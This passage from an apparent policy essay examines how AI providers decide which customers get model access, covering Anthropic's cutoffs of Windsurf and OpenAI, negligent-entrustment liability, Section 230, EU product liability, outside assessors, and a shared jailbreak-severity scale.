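The first concerned Windsurf, a programming tool that relied heavily on Claude. In June 2025, while OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice and had wanted to pay for full capacity. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told a TechCrunch event that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers that would stay.

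These are understandable commercial reasons. A company with limited capacity has to turn some customers away, and few companies would choose to supply a competitor's new subsidiary. But the sale had not gone through, and Windsurf's users, through no fault of their own, had to find another way to use Claude or change models within days. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and Cognition, another AI company, bought Windsurf in July. Windsurf then regained access to the latest Claude models, which suggests that its ownership had mattered more than how it used them.

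In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Wired reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, and the company said OpenAI's technical staff had broken those terms by using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models is standard in the industry and helps improve safety, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluation.

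The second decision is easier to defend because Anthropic had a written rule. But a rival's safety tests and product research can use the same prompts, and if the provider alone decides which is which, it can restrict the research most likely to embarrass it. Neither decision rested on whether the customer could manage its risks, and Anthropic didn't claim otherwise. But a provider that routinely made that judgment could give a safety reason for a commercial decision, and outsiders would find it difficult to prove that it had.

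Competition law offers limited protection to rivals that a provider refuses to serve. American courts generally let companies choose whom to deal with, even when a refusal hurts a competitor, although a dominant company may be liable if it ends a profitable arrangement to harm a rival. A provider could go beyond the law by committing to state whether each refusal is commercial or about safety, give rivals' users the same notice as other customers' users, and send any safety refusal of a competitor to an outside reviewer. The reviewer could compare the rival's file with anonymized files of approved customers.

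### Liability for what a provider knows

Fear of lawsuits could lead providers to assess customers carefully or to avoid learning anything about them. In many American states, people who supply something can be liable for injuries that result if they knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient was likely to use it dangerously. Lawyers call this negligent entrustment, and the usual example is lending a car to a drunk driver. It is uncertain whether courts would apply the doctrine to AI model access, since it developed around physical objects. Still, a review noting that the second insurer has no logs would help a policyholder's lawyer show that the provider knew about the problem.

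Liability can discourage providers from reviewing their customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviews cut the expected harm from $10 million to $6 million. If courts make a provider that never looked pay 10 per cent of the harm, and one whose files show the danger pay 30 per cent, a provider can expect to pay $1 million without reviews and $1.8 million with them.

| Legal rule | Provider pays without a review | Provider pays with a review |
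|---|---|---|
| Only actual knowledge raises its share | $1 million | $1.8 million |
| Courts also count what a reasonable review would have found | $3 million | $1.8 million |
| A provider that reviews and acts on the results keeps the lower share | $1 million | $0.6 million |

Under the first rule, the provider loses $800,000 if it reviews customers, plus the cost of the reviews, even though they prevent $4 million of harm. The second rule gives it a reason to spend up to $1.2 million on reviews, compared with $400,000 under the third, but courts would have to decide what review is reasonable for a provider with thousands of customers. If they set the standard too high, providers would refuse small customers whose business isn't worth the paperwork.

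American internet law had a similar problem. In 1991 a court found that CompuServe, which didn't review what others published on its service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had no reason to know about. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, largely because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Prodigy was therefore worse off for trying to control abuse. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects online services whether or not they moderate. This removed the legal penalty for reviewing content, but it also protects services that review content and then do nothing about abuse.

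A safe harbour for AI providers should therefore depend on what they do after a review. It should protect a provider that set a deadline for the missing logs and restricted the payment tool, but not one that filed the report and changed nothing. US law already protects banks from civil claims for reporting suspicious activity to the government, and a similar protection could cover a provider that warns an insurance regulator in good faith.

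In Europe, a revised product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. That makes a provider's knowledge about its customer matter less, so the directive does less to discourage providers from reviewing customers. But it also does little to encourage reviews, since an insurer's decision to employ no clerks isn't a defect in the model.

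### Independent assessors and shared standards

An outside assessor could examine a customer once and let several providers rely on the result. A small firm would fill in only one set of forms, and a customer that competes with a provider could open its systems to the assessor instead of to a competitor. Providers would see the findings without collecting every internal document, but they would still have to act on those findings.

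The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a version of this for the government's process. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Under its proposal, federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would assess the evaluation standards, because their contracts restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers for money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on an organisation's function. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

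With criteria based on function, a water company could tell whether it was the right kind of organisation. The criteria should also cover capacity to manage risks, because an essential water company can still be badly run. Research centres that can test a frontier model may be too scarce and expensive to assess thousands of insurers, so ordinary customers would need cheaper assessors.

The record of outside certification gives reason for caution. Adding certification to Responsible Care had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents, perhaps partly because members chose their own auditors. Under the payment card industry's shared security standard, large merchants bring in qualified assessors and small ones mostly fill in a questionnaire. Target, the American retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013, and within about two months thieves had begun stealing some 40 million card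 numbers from it. One failure doesn't discredit the standard, but a provider relying on the certificate alone would have thought Target secure just before the breach.

A better scheme would assign assessors to customers and pay them from a common fund, so that strict assessors wouldn't lose work. Random repeat audits, unannounced tests and reassessment after major changes would matter as much as they do in a provider's own reviews. The provider would still decide on access, since the assessor may know little about the latest model. But the provider would have to explain in writing any decision that went against the assessor's findings.

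Somebody also has to write the standard. After the Fable affair, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards). The scale would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to use and to find. If officials and Anthropic had shared such a scale in June, they could at least have based their arguments on the same four criteria.

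No comparable standard exists for customers' capacity to manage risks, and large providers and their partners should not write one alone. They could set requirements that only large companies can afford, or leave out duties they don't want, such as supplying usable logging tools. Small customers, insurance and hospital regulators, and consumer groups like PIRG should also have votes on it.
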